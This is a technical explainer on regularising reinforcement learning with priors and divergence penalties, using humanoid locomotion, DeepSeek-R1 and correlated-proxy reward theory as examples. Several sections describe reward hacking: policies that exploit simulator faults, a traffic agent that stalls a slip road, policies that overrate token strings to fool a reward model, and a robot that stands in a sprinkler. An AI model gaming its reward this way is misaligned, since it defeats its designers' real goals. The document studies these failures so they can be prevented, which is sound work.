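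Liu and Lau compared the student with a humanoid that had learned from the speed reward alone. Both moved at 4 metres per second, the speed the teacher had trained for. The student's mean squared error relative to the teacher was lower on all five measures, by 44.4% on average. It was 71% lower for pelvis height and about 62% lower for both coordinates of the right foot, but for the left foot it was only 24% lower horizontally and 2% lower vertically. The student's horizontal error was 2.7 times as large for the left foot as for the right, compared with 1.3 times for the other humanoid. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that the teacher improved symmetry.

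The errors measure closeness to the teacher, which the training rewarded directly. They are weak evidence of naturalness, because the evaluation used no human raters or recordings of people. The teacher also has no arms, knees or torso, so it gives no guidance on how the student should move its own. A second student, with a target of 1 metre per second, learned from the same fast reference. Its movements looked closer to the teacher's than those of a humanoid without guidance, but Liu and Lau gave no error figures for it because the dynamics at low speed are so different. All the tests were in simulation on flat ground.

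### Habits learned with the goal hidden

An agent that has several goals can learn a prior from its own actions. Galashov and colleagues trained two networks at once. The policy learned from the reward minus a KL penalty, and a second network, the default policy, learned to predict the policy's actions. If the default policy had the same information as the policy, it could copy the policy and the penalty would vanish. The researchers therefore gave it less information, which they call information asymmetry. In many experiments, the default policy received the state of the robot's body but not the location of its target.

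Without the target, the default policy can do no better than predict the average of what the policy does in the same bodily state across all targets. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, write this average as

π₀(a | x) = Σ p(w | x) π_w(a | x)

Here x is what the default policy observes, w is the task, π_w is the policy for that task, and p(w | x) is the probability that the agent is doing task w when it observes x.

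Suppose a robot has two equally likely targets, one to its left and one to its right. In mid-stride it swings the same leg forward whichever target it has, so the average matches the policy and the penalty is zero. Where the robot has to turn, the average gives each direction a probability of 50%, so the penalty for turning either way is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The policy is penalised only when its action depends on the target, which encourages it to use the same gait for every target except when turning. Galashov and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated four-legged robot. Its divergence from the default policy was low between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the robot had to stop and turn.

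The same holds in general. Let g be the hidden goal and π̄(a | x) the true average of the policy over goals. The logarithm inside the KL penalty splits into two parts:

ln[π(a | g, x) / π₀(a | x)] = ln[π(a | g, x) / π̄(a | x)] + ln[π̄(a | x) / π₀(a | x)]

The first part, averaged over goals and actions, is the mutual information between the goal and the action, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second part is the default policy's prediction error, which is never negative. The penalty therefore limits how much the agent's actions can depend on the information hidden from the default policy.

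The benefit varies greatly between tasks. When the simulated humanoid and four-legged robot were rewarded only for reaching a goal, they learned considerably faster with a default policy than with an entropy bonus. When the reward grew steadily with progress, or the body was a simple jumping ball, the default policy made little or no difference. Galashov and colleagues suggest that such a reward already gives enough guidance, and that a simple body has few habits worth learning.

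A default policy can help even if it receives no observations. On 30 first-person video-game tasks, the researchers gave the agent 648 possible actions and trained a default policy with the same action probabilities in every state. It learned to move forwards about 70% of the time and backwards about 10%. Agents with this prior did better than agents with a uniform one. The advantage disappeared with a smaller, hand-picked set of actions, because that set already favoured moving forwards.

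The choice of what to hide determines which habit the default policy learns. Tirumala and colleagues had a four-legged robot push a box to one target and then walk to another. Given only information about the robot's body, the default policy learned to wander. Given the box's position as well, it learned to push the box around. Given the targets' positions instead, it learned to walk towards them. The main policy learned fastest when the default policy had information about the body and the box. Most policies could easily get stuck after learning to walk to the target, without ever receiving the reward for moving the box.

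In another experiment, the default policy had a memory and learned which targets tended to follow one another. With this policy, the agent learned a new task with a common sequence of targets faster than it did with a default policy without memory.

A prior can fail if its mathematical form is too simple. In an example from Tirumala and colleagues, a hidden light determines whether the right action is −1 (left) or +1 (right). A single normal distribution fitted to both cases has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its density is about 1.65 times higher at 0, which is never correct, than at either correct action. Tirumala and colleagues fix this by adding a latent variable, an internal random choice that lets the prior represent separate alternatives. The prior must also cover the solution to any later task, because the policy can't learn behaviour that has zero prior probability.

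The main limitation for naturalness is that the prior contains only the agent's own habits. Galashov and colleagues note that their objective favours no particular behaviour in advance. If the robot learns to hop towards every target, the default policy will hop too, and the penalty will help preserve the hop. Exploiting a simulator fault would become a habit in the same way if it increased reward in every task.

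### An earlier snapshot of the model

For a network that already works, the simplest prior is a frozen copy. It needs no new data and covers every situation that the network can handle. But it also has the network's faults, and training can amplify them with little divergence from the prior. For example, a habit with a prior probability of 30% can become universal with a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats.

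*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an inherited fault of this kind. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic problems, rewarding correct answers and adherence to a fixed format. The model's reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek traces this to the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. Training included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001 and the reference model had the same bilingual background.

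*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports a related drift under the same training algorithm. As training went on, the models' reasoning reverted to the language that dominated their original training text, and their performance in languages with little training text fell severely.

DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times in R1-Zero's 10,400 steps. A moving reference slows drift but doesn't limit the total. Suppose a habit starts with a probability of one in a million, and that probability doubles between replacements. After 20 doublings, the habit is almost certain. The policy is then 13.8 nats from the original reference, though it was never more than about 0.7 nats from its current one.

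Using the four-legged robot, Galashov and colleagues compared a snapshot of the policy, updated every 100 steps, with a default policy that was not given the target. Both priors improved on training without one, but the default policy did better. A snapshot has all the information the policy has, so it does less to make the policy behave alike in different situations.

### Rules written by hand

A rule can correct a fault in the snapshot. To reduce language mixing in R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. A program can compute this without a learned reward model. DeepSeek avoided such models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies tended to exploit them during large-scale training.

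DeepSeek tested the rule on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the rule, the model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in language as training continued. With the rule, consistency remained stable, maths scores were comparable and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because the text was easier for people to read. The effect on the full-size R1 may differ.

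The rule only counts words in the right language, so reasoning can score well and still be hard to follow, and a model could raise its score by padding the text with such words. R1 also had help from demonstrations, since DeepSeek trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style before reinforcement learning.

A designer can also write the whole prior by hand. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, did this for an agent navigating a six-by-six grid. Their prior gave turning left a probability of 0, going straight 0.6 and turning right 0.4. The penalty was the average squared difference between these probabilities and the policy's, with a λ of 2. The trained agent reached a destination on its left through a series of right turns.

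With a KL penalty, the zero would have ruled out left turns completely. The squared penalty for a policy that always turns left is only about 1, so a large enough reward could still outweigh it. Because the numbers are the same in every state, the rule is easy for anyone to read, but it ignores circumstances. A driving rule like this would discourage a swerve to the left even if the swerve would prevent a collision.

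### No demonstrations at all, or none for this task

"Without demonstrations" can mean two things. In the strict sense, nobody supplied examples of good behaviour at any stage, as with Liu and Lau's walker, the self-learned default policies and the grid agent. In the looser sense, nobody demonstrated the particular task, but the prior still came from recordings of something else.

BFM-Zero is demonstration-free only in the looser sense, because it still relies on human motion capture. Li and colleagues call its training unsupervised because it needs no task rewards and no labels on the recorded motions.

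Wang and colleagues make the more precise claim that their robot adapts its steps to stairs, slopes and scattered blocks "without terrain-specific demonstrations". Training used 40 motion-capture sequences, all recorded on flat ground. These recordings are useful on other terrain because the discriminator that scores naturalness receives the state of the body but no information about the ground. The policy receives depth-camera images and learns where to put the robot's feet. Hiding the terrain from the discriminator resembles hiding the goal from a default policy.

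In simulation, with motions from outside the training set, the robot recovered from 61% of pushes across seven types of terrain. The separation is probably imperfect, because a high step onto a stair may look unnatural compared with recordings made on a flat floor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of the recordings and training terrains still limits what the robot can do.

R1-Zero also works without demonstrations only in the looser sense. Its reinforcement learning used no human-labelled reasoning, but its base model had already learned from a large body of human text. This matters when applying these methods elsewhere, because there may be no flat-ground recordings to reuse for a machine with an unfamiliar body, and no pretrained model for a new kind of data.

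### Choosing a substitute

| Substitute | What the designer supplies | Demonstrations | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical penalties | A list of faults and their weights | None | Faults missing from the list go unpunished | Protecting hardware, alongside another prior |
| Reduced-order model | A simple machine with the right mechanics | None | No guidance on parts that the model lacks | Walking and other rhythmic movement |
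| Self-learned default policy | Related tasks and a choice of what to hide | None | Preserves the agent's own odd habits | Learning faster when rewards are rare |
| Earlier snapshot | A model that already behaves acceptably | Usually in its earlier training | Keeps the model's faults | Retaining existing abilities |
| Hand-written rule | A property that a program can measure | None | Covers only what it measures | Correcting one known fault |

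For a legged robot with no recordings, a sensible start is a reduced-order model for the gait and physical penalties for the hardware. Any recordings of an easier version of the task are probably worth using, with the new part of the task hidden from the prior. A self-learned default policy suits an agent whose reward is reliable but rare. It protects poorly against a faulty reward, because it learns from the behaviour that the reward produces.

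A snapshot is the natural prior for a language model, with rules added for faults that a program can detect. Designers should look for those faults before they freeze the snapshot. If they plan to update the snapshot during training, they should keep the original and measure the total drift from it.

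## Choosing how to measure distance from the prior

To penalise a policy for leaving its prior, a designer can compare either the actions the two would choose in the same situation or the situations they end up in. The designer also needs a formula that expresses the difference between two probability distributions as one number. The usual choice is the KL divergence between action distributions, which is easy to compute during training. But a policy can reach very different situations through actions that look almost normal, and KL divergence increases only slightly when a one-in-a-million event becomes a one-in-a-thousand event.

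### Comparing actions and comparing states

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe policies that control the insulin supply of a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The prior imitates a conventional controller. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy reward favours spending less on insulin. One policy chose doses very close to the prior's, only slightly smaller on average. These small shortfalls added up and moved the patient's typical glucose level far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the difference in doses would have stayed low throughout.

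A comparison of glucose levels would have caught the problem. The general tool for this is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state s and takes each action a there:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s at step t, a at step t)

The sum runs over all time steps t. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor 1 − γ makes the measure sum to one. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for every state-action pair, each weighted by the occupancy measure. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same average reward under any reward function of states and actions, including a true reward that nobody has written down.

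A small divergence between action distributions gives no such assurance. Suppose a robot nearly always starts in a good state, and at each step the prior has a 1% chance of moving it to a permanent bad state. A new policy raises that chance to 2%. The KL divergence between their action distributions is only 0.004 nats per step, but at γ = 0.99 the share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 67%. If the proxy reward favours the bad state, the policy gains proxy reward while the true reward falls. Lengthening the horizon and reducing both chances in proportion can make the per-step penalty arbitrarily small while leaving the damage almost unchanged.

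Laidlaw and colleagues use this construction to prove a result about any penalty that is an increasing function of the average f-divergence per step, for any f-divergence, including KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, there is some environment in which a policy scores better than the prior on the penalised objective but worse on the true reward.

The proof concerns the average per step. The discounted total over a run is a stricter measure, because it is never smaller than the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures. This supports Cohen and colleagues' advice to monitor totals. But the total also counts harmless differences, such as taking a different route to the same place.

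For a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one reply, the two comparisons give the same result, because the policy has no influence over the prompt and only the reply can differ. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the total KL divergence is also the same if one treats each token as a separate action, since only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They expect the two comparisons to differ when models train on conversations with several turns or on tasks with tools.

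### Three ways to price a rare event

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It equals the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one set into the other. Where KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the prior's, chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1] = Σ [π(a) − π₀(a)]² / π₀(a)

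The same formulas apply to occupancy measures, with state-action pairs in place of actions. The table gives the penalty for raising an event's probability to one in a thousand.

| Probability under the prior | Total variation | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 0.008 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.006 | 1.0 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| Zero | 0.001 | Infinite | Infinite |

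Total variation hardly distinguishes these cases. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy maximising reward under a limit on total variation makes only the actions with the highest possible reward more likely than they are under the prior. For the earlier robot that could walk, jog or exploit a simulator fault, the best policy under a limit of 0.1 moves ten percentage points of probability from walking, which has the lowest reward, to the exploit, and leaves jogging unchanged.

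The result holds even if the prior is a perfect copy of trusted people. Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found a weakness in KL penalties that comes from using a prior that only imitates such people. They still prefer KL because a policy with a finite KL divergence from the prior can't produce outcomes that are impossible under the prior.

KL and chi-squared both block impossible events but treat rare ones differently. As the logarithm of the ratio grows, the KL penalty on an event rises in proportion to it, while the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially. This changes the optimal policy too. Suppose the designer subtracts λ times the chi-squared divergence from the reward. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so r(a) − 2λ[π(a)/π₀(a) − 1] has to be equal for all actions. Solving for π gives

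π(a) = π₀(a) [1 + (r(a) − r̄)/(2λ)]

where r̄ is the prior's average reward. (The formula applies as long as no probability comes out negative.) An action's probability now grows in a straight line with its reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

With a KL penalty at λ = 2, the robot spends 54% of its time walking, 37% jogging and 9% exploiting. With a chi-squared penalty at λ = 0.28, it still spends 9% of its time exploiting, but 63% jogging and 27% walking. The expected true reward is 1.54 under the chi-squared penalty, 1.27 under the KL penalty and 1.28 under the prior alone. For the same amount of exploiting, the chi-squared penalty leaves more room to improve ordinary behaviour.

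### Errors with heavy tails

A reward model may be accurate about nearly every answer and very wrong about a few. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when such errors make a KL penalty fail. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and look at how quickly the chance of an error larger than x falls as x grows. The error is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) P(error > x) tends to infinity for every positive t.

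Suppose that under the prior the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. A policy could raise the chance of errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This would add at least 1 to the average proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the prior of 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to one in a million would also add at least 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.00003 nats. Going further into the tail can raise the average proxy reward by any amount while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy behaves like the prior the rest of the time, so its true reward is no better.

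This doesn't work with a light tail. If the chance of an error above x is e⁻ˣ, the same two manoeuvres each take about 1 nat, and that amount doesn't fall further out in the tail.

Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring KL divergence between occupancy measures does not remove the weakness, but chi-squared divergence often does. In the heavy-tailed example, the two manoeuvres have chi-squared divergences of about 1,000 and 1,000,000, so the penalty for exploiting extreme errors becomes larger. This protection requires the reward to have finite variance under the prior. Some heavy-tailed rewards have infinite variance, and a chi-squared penalty can fail for those too.

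Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. This can fail without independence, as in a case they describe where large errors occur only among answers of middling quality. Nearly all the highest-scoring answers are then middling, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

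To see which case applies in practice, the team examined two openly available reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The team then searched for token strings that Starling would overrate. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have moved the policy about 13 nats from the prior and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for that much divergence.

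Two models are a small sample, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. The measurements were also of the whole reward, and the error alone could in principle have a different tail. If the errors are light-tailed, as they appear to be, heavy tails cannot explain why language models get worse when trained too hard on a reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the true reward causes the decline.

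Their theorem also proves only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. A reward with fixed upper and lower limits avoids the problem, since its errors cannot be extreme. But limits can introduce a new error. If a designer caps the reward of a stock-trading agent, for example, the reward no longer reflects the full size of the largest gains and losses.

### A guarantee based on correlation

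The argument for chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures is stronger, and it starts from a definition of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive over the states and actions the prior visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the prior.

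Their traffic example fits this definition. A designer wants short commutes and rewards average speed. With ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But a policy that controls a few of the cars can stop one on a motorway slip road indefinitely. Cars already on the motorway then go faster because nobody merges, while the commutes of those stuck behind the stopped car keep growing. Human drivers almost never do this, so nothing in the prior's behaviour showed that the correlation would fail.

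The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also allows the proxy to be wrong by any amount in states the prior never visits. An older definition, by Skalse and colleagues, counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was essentially a rescaled true reward, which hardly any real proxy is. But the new definition does not count a policy as reward hacking until its true reward falls below the prior's, even if the policy has already lost most of its early improvement.

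Theorem 5.1 in the paper sets a floor under the true reward:

G_true ≥ (1/r) [G_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here G_true is the policy's gain in true reward over the prior, in units of the true reward's standard deviation under the prior. G_proxy is the gain in proxy reward, in units of the proxy's standard deviation. χ² is the divergence between the occupancy measures of the policy and the prior.

If the correlation r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy at a chi-squared divergence of 1 has a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound for the same proxy gain is (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25, so the policy may still be better than the prior but isn't guaranteed to be. The lower bound is zero at a divergence of about 2.8.

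To prove this, we put both rewards in standard units and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for, and its variance under the prior is 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one occupancy measure to another can change the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) χ²) to the proxy gain, and the rest of the gain must come from the true reward.

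At a given divergence, the best available guarantee is weaker for a poor proxy, despite the factor 1/r. The same inequality limits the proxy gain to √χ², so the gain of one standard deviation at a divergence of 1 was the largest possible. At that divergence, the best guarantee is 0.5 for a correlation of 0.8 and only 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

To apply the theorem, a designer must estimate the correlation r, which also determines a suitable value of λ. For a reward learned from data, Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 0.8 if the mean squared error on the prior's behaviour is at most a fifth of the true reward's variance. They also construct environments in which no policy has a floor above zero, even though some policy beats the prior on both rewards.

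### Tests in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic and insulin problems and three others. In a pandemic simulation, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political consequences. In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered. In the last test, they fine-tune a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

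The team tried a range of strengths for each penalty and trained five policies at each strength. The table shows the median true reward at the best strength, where higher is better. For the language model, the two comparisons are equivalent, so the occupancy rows are blank.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
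| Prior alone | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

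Every policy trained without a penalty scored far below its prior. Action penalties prevented this, but in two environments they brought no clear improvement over the prior. In insulin control, policies trained with either action penalty did slightly worse than the prior. In the pandemic environment, the policy trained with the KL penalty scored 0.06 above the prior, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs.

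Occupancy penalties did much better than action penalties with insulin, achieving about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, but they achieved only about 11% in the pandemic. They added little in traffic, where action penalties already worked well. Whether the penalty compared actions or occupancies generally mattered more than whether it used KL or chi-squared. The grid was the main exception. The chi-squared policy there beat training on the true reward, so the bottom row is not a strict upper limit.

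Measuring occupancy over states alone gave mixed results. In the pandemic it raised the best score to −10.24. In traffic, the chi-squared version fell to −2.18, hardly better than the prior.

For the language model, the main advantage of chi-squared over KL was reliability. GPT-4o mini compared each trained model's answers with the prior's. The five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The median KL run won 51.5%, but one of the five KL runs won only 12%.

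These results show how well each penalty can perform with ideal tuning, because the team used the true reward to choose the best strength. A designer with only a proxy could not do this.

### Preparing for the worst reward

The theorem holds for every true reward with the stated correlation, but the objective derived from it is not the best possible defence against all of them. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train for the worst case directly. Their objective is

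max over π, min over R, of the average of R under μ_π

where R can be any reward that has correlation r with the proxy on the prior's behaviour, along with a fixed mean and variance. The policy looks for the best behaviour while an imaginary opponent picks the least favourable reward. Liu and colleagues solve the opponent's problem exactly. In standard units, the policy's worst-case gain over the prior is

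r G_proxy − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G_proxy²)

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, this floor is 0.8 at a chi-squared divergence of 1, where the earlier floor is 0.5. At a divergence of 4, this floor is −0.24 and the earlier one is −0.25. Both formulas reach zero at the same divergence, so the same policies are certain to beat the prior under either one, but the best of those policies can differ between them.

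Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared occupancy method in the same five environments. The worst-case columns are in standard deviations of reward under the prior and exclude runs that entered states the prior never visits. Liu and colleagues' scores for the priors differ from those in the previous table, so scores can be safely compared only within this table.

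| Environment | Prior, true reward | Older method, true reward | Max-min, true reward | Older method, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands for true reward) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
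| Tomato grid | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

The new method wins every worst-case comparison, sometimes by a huge margin, which is unsurprising because it optimises the worst case. An adversary that can choose any correlated reward will also choose some very implausible ones. On the true reward, the older method still did better in traffic, the language model and the grid. However, it had an advantage in tuning, because its designers set its strength using the true reward, whereas Liu and colleagues chose r by worst-case performance, which requires only the proxy.

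A fairer test of robustness used rewards that a designer might plausibly have meant. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, the team drew 1,000 rewards with a given correlation to the proxy, each a random weighting of the features in the true reward, such as commute time and the gap between cars. Over a wide range of correlations, the max-min policy had the highest average reward and the lowest variance.

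Liu and colleagues also trained a version whose opponent can use only weighted sums of the features in the proxy reward. This restriction makes the opponent less extreme, and the true reward improved to −675 in traffic and −9.90 in the pandemic. The opponent's weights also indicate where a policy is vulnerable. Against the general max-min policy in traffic, nearly all the weight fell on the gap between cars. But the restricted version needs sensible features, and they did not try it on insulin because choosing among the simulator's many health measures would have required medical knowledge.

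The method also depends heavily on the assumed correlation, r. In the tomato grid, the true reward was 8.24 with r set to 0.4, but 0.16 at 0.7 and 0.13 at 0.1.

### Coverage and estimation

All these guarantees require the prior to visit every state and action that the policy visits. For states and actions the prior never visits, the correlation places no limit on the true reward, so the opponent in the max-min problem can make it arbitrarily low. The requirement also rules out good behaviour that the prior never shows, so a policy that satisfies it cannot improve if the only way to improve is to enter a new state.

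The designer can loosen this restriction by choosing what counts as a state, much as Wang and colleagues hid the terrain from their stair-climbing robot's discriminator. But the description of a state can leave out too much. If it includes poses but not velocities, a robot that walks backwards through the same poses has the same state occupancy as one that walks forwards. Because the theorem is about reward, a policy can also satisfy it and still look odd in ways that the true reward does not measure.

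Nobody can calculate the occupancy measure of a large system exactly, so both teams train a discriminator to tell the policy's states and actions from the prior's. An ideal discriminator's output, d, is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's occupancy measure to the prior's, so the average of eᵈ − 1 over the policy's visits gives the chi-squared divergence. The exponential magnifies errors in d, so if d should be 5 and the network gives 6, the estimated ratio is 403 instead of 148.

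To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty on any one visit and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimated the overall divergence. An exploit that takes up one visit in a thousand could be left out of that estimate entirely, though each visit would still be penalised up to the cap. In the insulin problem, they found that the discriminator's output closely matched the exact ratio for glucose levels.

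Liu and colleagues found that the older method's discriminators were undertrained. In the traffic problem, its policy spent about 0.04% of its time in states and actions that the prior never visited, which an accurate chi-squared penalty should have prevented. Training the discriminator for longer halved that share, and the max-min policy spent no time there. With the older method, however, better estimates raised the true reward in the pandemic and insulin problems but lowered it in the traffic and grid problems.

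The discriminators detected no unvisited states in the pandemic and insulin problems, but Liu and colleagues suspect that the discriminators may have missed some. The team's bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data. The KL divergence between action distributions avoids this estimation when the prior is a network, because the policy and prior networks supply the probabilities directly.

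## Building the penalty into training with regularisation critics

An action can make a robot stumble a second or more later. Suppose a humanoid can reach its target by lunging or by taking an ordinary step. The lunge looks acceptable at first but leads to awkward poses that no action can prevent by the time they appear. A penalty on the current pose comes too late to discourage the lunge, so training needs an estimate of how natural each action's consequences will be at the time the robot chooses between them.

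That estimate comes from a critic, a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the discounted sum of later rewards. A regularisation critic predicts future penalties or naturalness scores instead of task reward. For illustration, suppose the lunge scores +0.20 for naturalness at each of the next ten time steps, −1.39 at each of the following thirty, and 0 after that. With a discount factor γ of 0.98, the total is about −24. An ordinary step that scores 0 throughout has a higher total, 0, but a rule that scored only the next pose would rank the lunge higher.

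After each step, temporal-difference learning moves the critic's prediction towards the score of the new state plus γ times the critic's prediction from that state. Over many updates, the low scores of the stumble spread back to the lunge.

The discount factor determines how much weight a critic gives to future costs. FB-CPR and BFM-Zero, the two humanoid systems in this section, both use 0.98, so the weights on future steps add up to 50. FB-CPR makes 30 decisions a second and BFM-Zero makes 50, so their critics have effective horizons of roughly 1.7 seconds and 1 second. A cost three seconds away has 16% of its full weight in FB-CPR and 5% in BFM-Zero. These horizons are long enough to account for a stumble, but a habit that causes harm a minute later hardly affects the critics' estimates.

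### Task and style in one reward

The simplest way to use a discriminator in training is to add its score to the task reward. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, did this for simulated characters. (AMP stands for adversarial motion priors.) Their discriminator looked at two successive states and learned to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the policy's. The style reward was

max[0, 1 − 0.25 (D − 1)²]

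where D is the discriminator's output. The reward is 1 when D is 1, 0.75 when D is 0, and zero when D is −1 or lower. The team gave the task and style rewards weights of 0.5 each and trained one value network to predict the total.

The discriminator received no information about the task, so the policy could combine recordings freely. In one test, a character rewarded for hitting a distant target learned to walk up to it and punch it, although each clip showed only walking or only punching. But each task needed its own policy and discriminator, trained on 100 to 300 million samples over 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

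Researchers still build on this design. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) sums the two rewards and uses separate discriminators for locomotion and recovery. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) keeps the AMP discriminator as its base and trains an adapter alongside it.

*ASE* (2022) trained policies for reusable skills rather than single tasks. It combined a discriminator with unsupervised skill learning, in which the policy learns a different behaviour for each vector it receives. Training used more than a decade of simulated experience. When Tirinzoni and colleagues re-implemented the method for comparison, they used one critic for the discriminator's score and another for the skill reward, a structure close to that of their own system. But the discriminator in this version received only the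 state, so its score could not reflect whether a natural movement matched the vector.

### FB-CPR step by step

Tirinzoni and colleagues trained their humanoid policy with FB-CPR (Forward-Backward representations with Conditional Policy Regularization). The policy receives z, a list of 256 numbers that specifies the intended behaviour. During training, z comes from a recorded clip 60% of the time, from a state in the agent's own experience 20% of the time, and from random choice the remaining 20%. This training uses no task rewards. A user can later convert a reward, a target pose or a motion into a suitable z without further training.

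Two networks estimate the task value, which is how well an action serves the intended behaviour. The backward network, B, turns each state into a vector. The forward network, F, takes a state, an action and z, and predicts where the policy will go. The dot product of F(s, a, z) and B(s′) gives the discounted number of future visits to s′, divided by how common s′ is in the training data. To convert a reward r into z, the program averages r(s)B(s) over that data. The value of an action is then F(s, a, z)·z.

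Suppose there are only two states, upright and fallen, each making up half the data, with B equal to (1, 0) and (0, 1). An action leads to 40 discounted visits to the upright state and 10 to the fallen one, so F is (80, 20). A reward of 1 for being upright gives z = (0.5, 0) and a value of 40. A reward of 1 for lying down gives z = (0, 0.5) and a value of 10. One forecast of future states therefore serves for both rewards. (In the real system F also depends on z, because the policy's later actions do.)

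FB-CPR rescales z to a fixed length, so doubling a reward leaves z unchanged. A user therefore cannot outweigh the regularisation by scaling up the reward, which is possible with the basic objective. B takes only states as input, so a reward's penalty on large joint commands has no effect on z. Tirinzoni and colleagues rely on the regularised training to prevent violent movements.

**The discriminator.** Recordings come without a z, so the program assigns one to each clip of eight frames, about a quarter of a second, by averaging B over the clip. The discriminator learns to distinguish recorded states paired with their clip's z from states the policy visited paired with the z it was following. Its output, D, is the estimated probability that a pair came from the recordings.

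The discriminator receives z along with the state so that it can detect natural movement that doesn't match z. Suppose half the recordings show walking and half show crawling. A policy that crawls when z means walking, and walks when z means crawling, would still visit the same states in the same proportions as the recordings, so a discriminator given only states could not detect the error.

**The style reward.** An ideal discriminator outputs

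D = p_M / (p_M + p_π)

where p_M and p_π are the probabilities of the pair in the recordings and in the policy's behaviour. So D/(1 − D) equals p_M/p_π, and the style reward is the logarithm of this ratio. At D = 0.2, the pair is four times as common in the policy's behaviour as in the recordings, and the reward is −1.39. At D = 0.5 the two are equally common and the reward is 0. At D = 0.9 the pair is nine times as common in the recordings, and the reward is 2.20.

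This reward averages −KL(p_π ‖ p_M) over the policy's visits, so maximising it minimises a KL divergence between occupancy measures, which here cover states and intended behaviours jointly. As the policy adopts a pose it had underused, the ratio falls and the reward for that pose shrinks.

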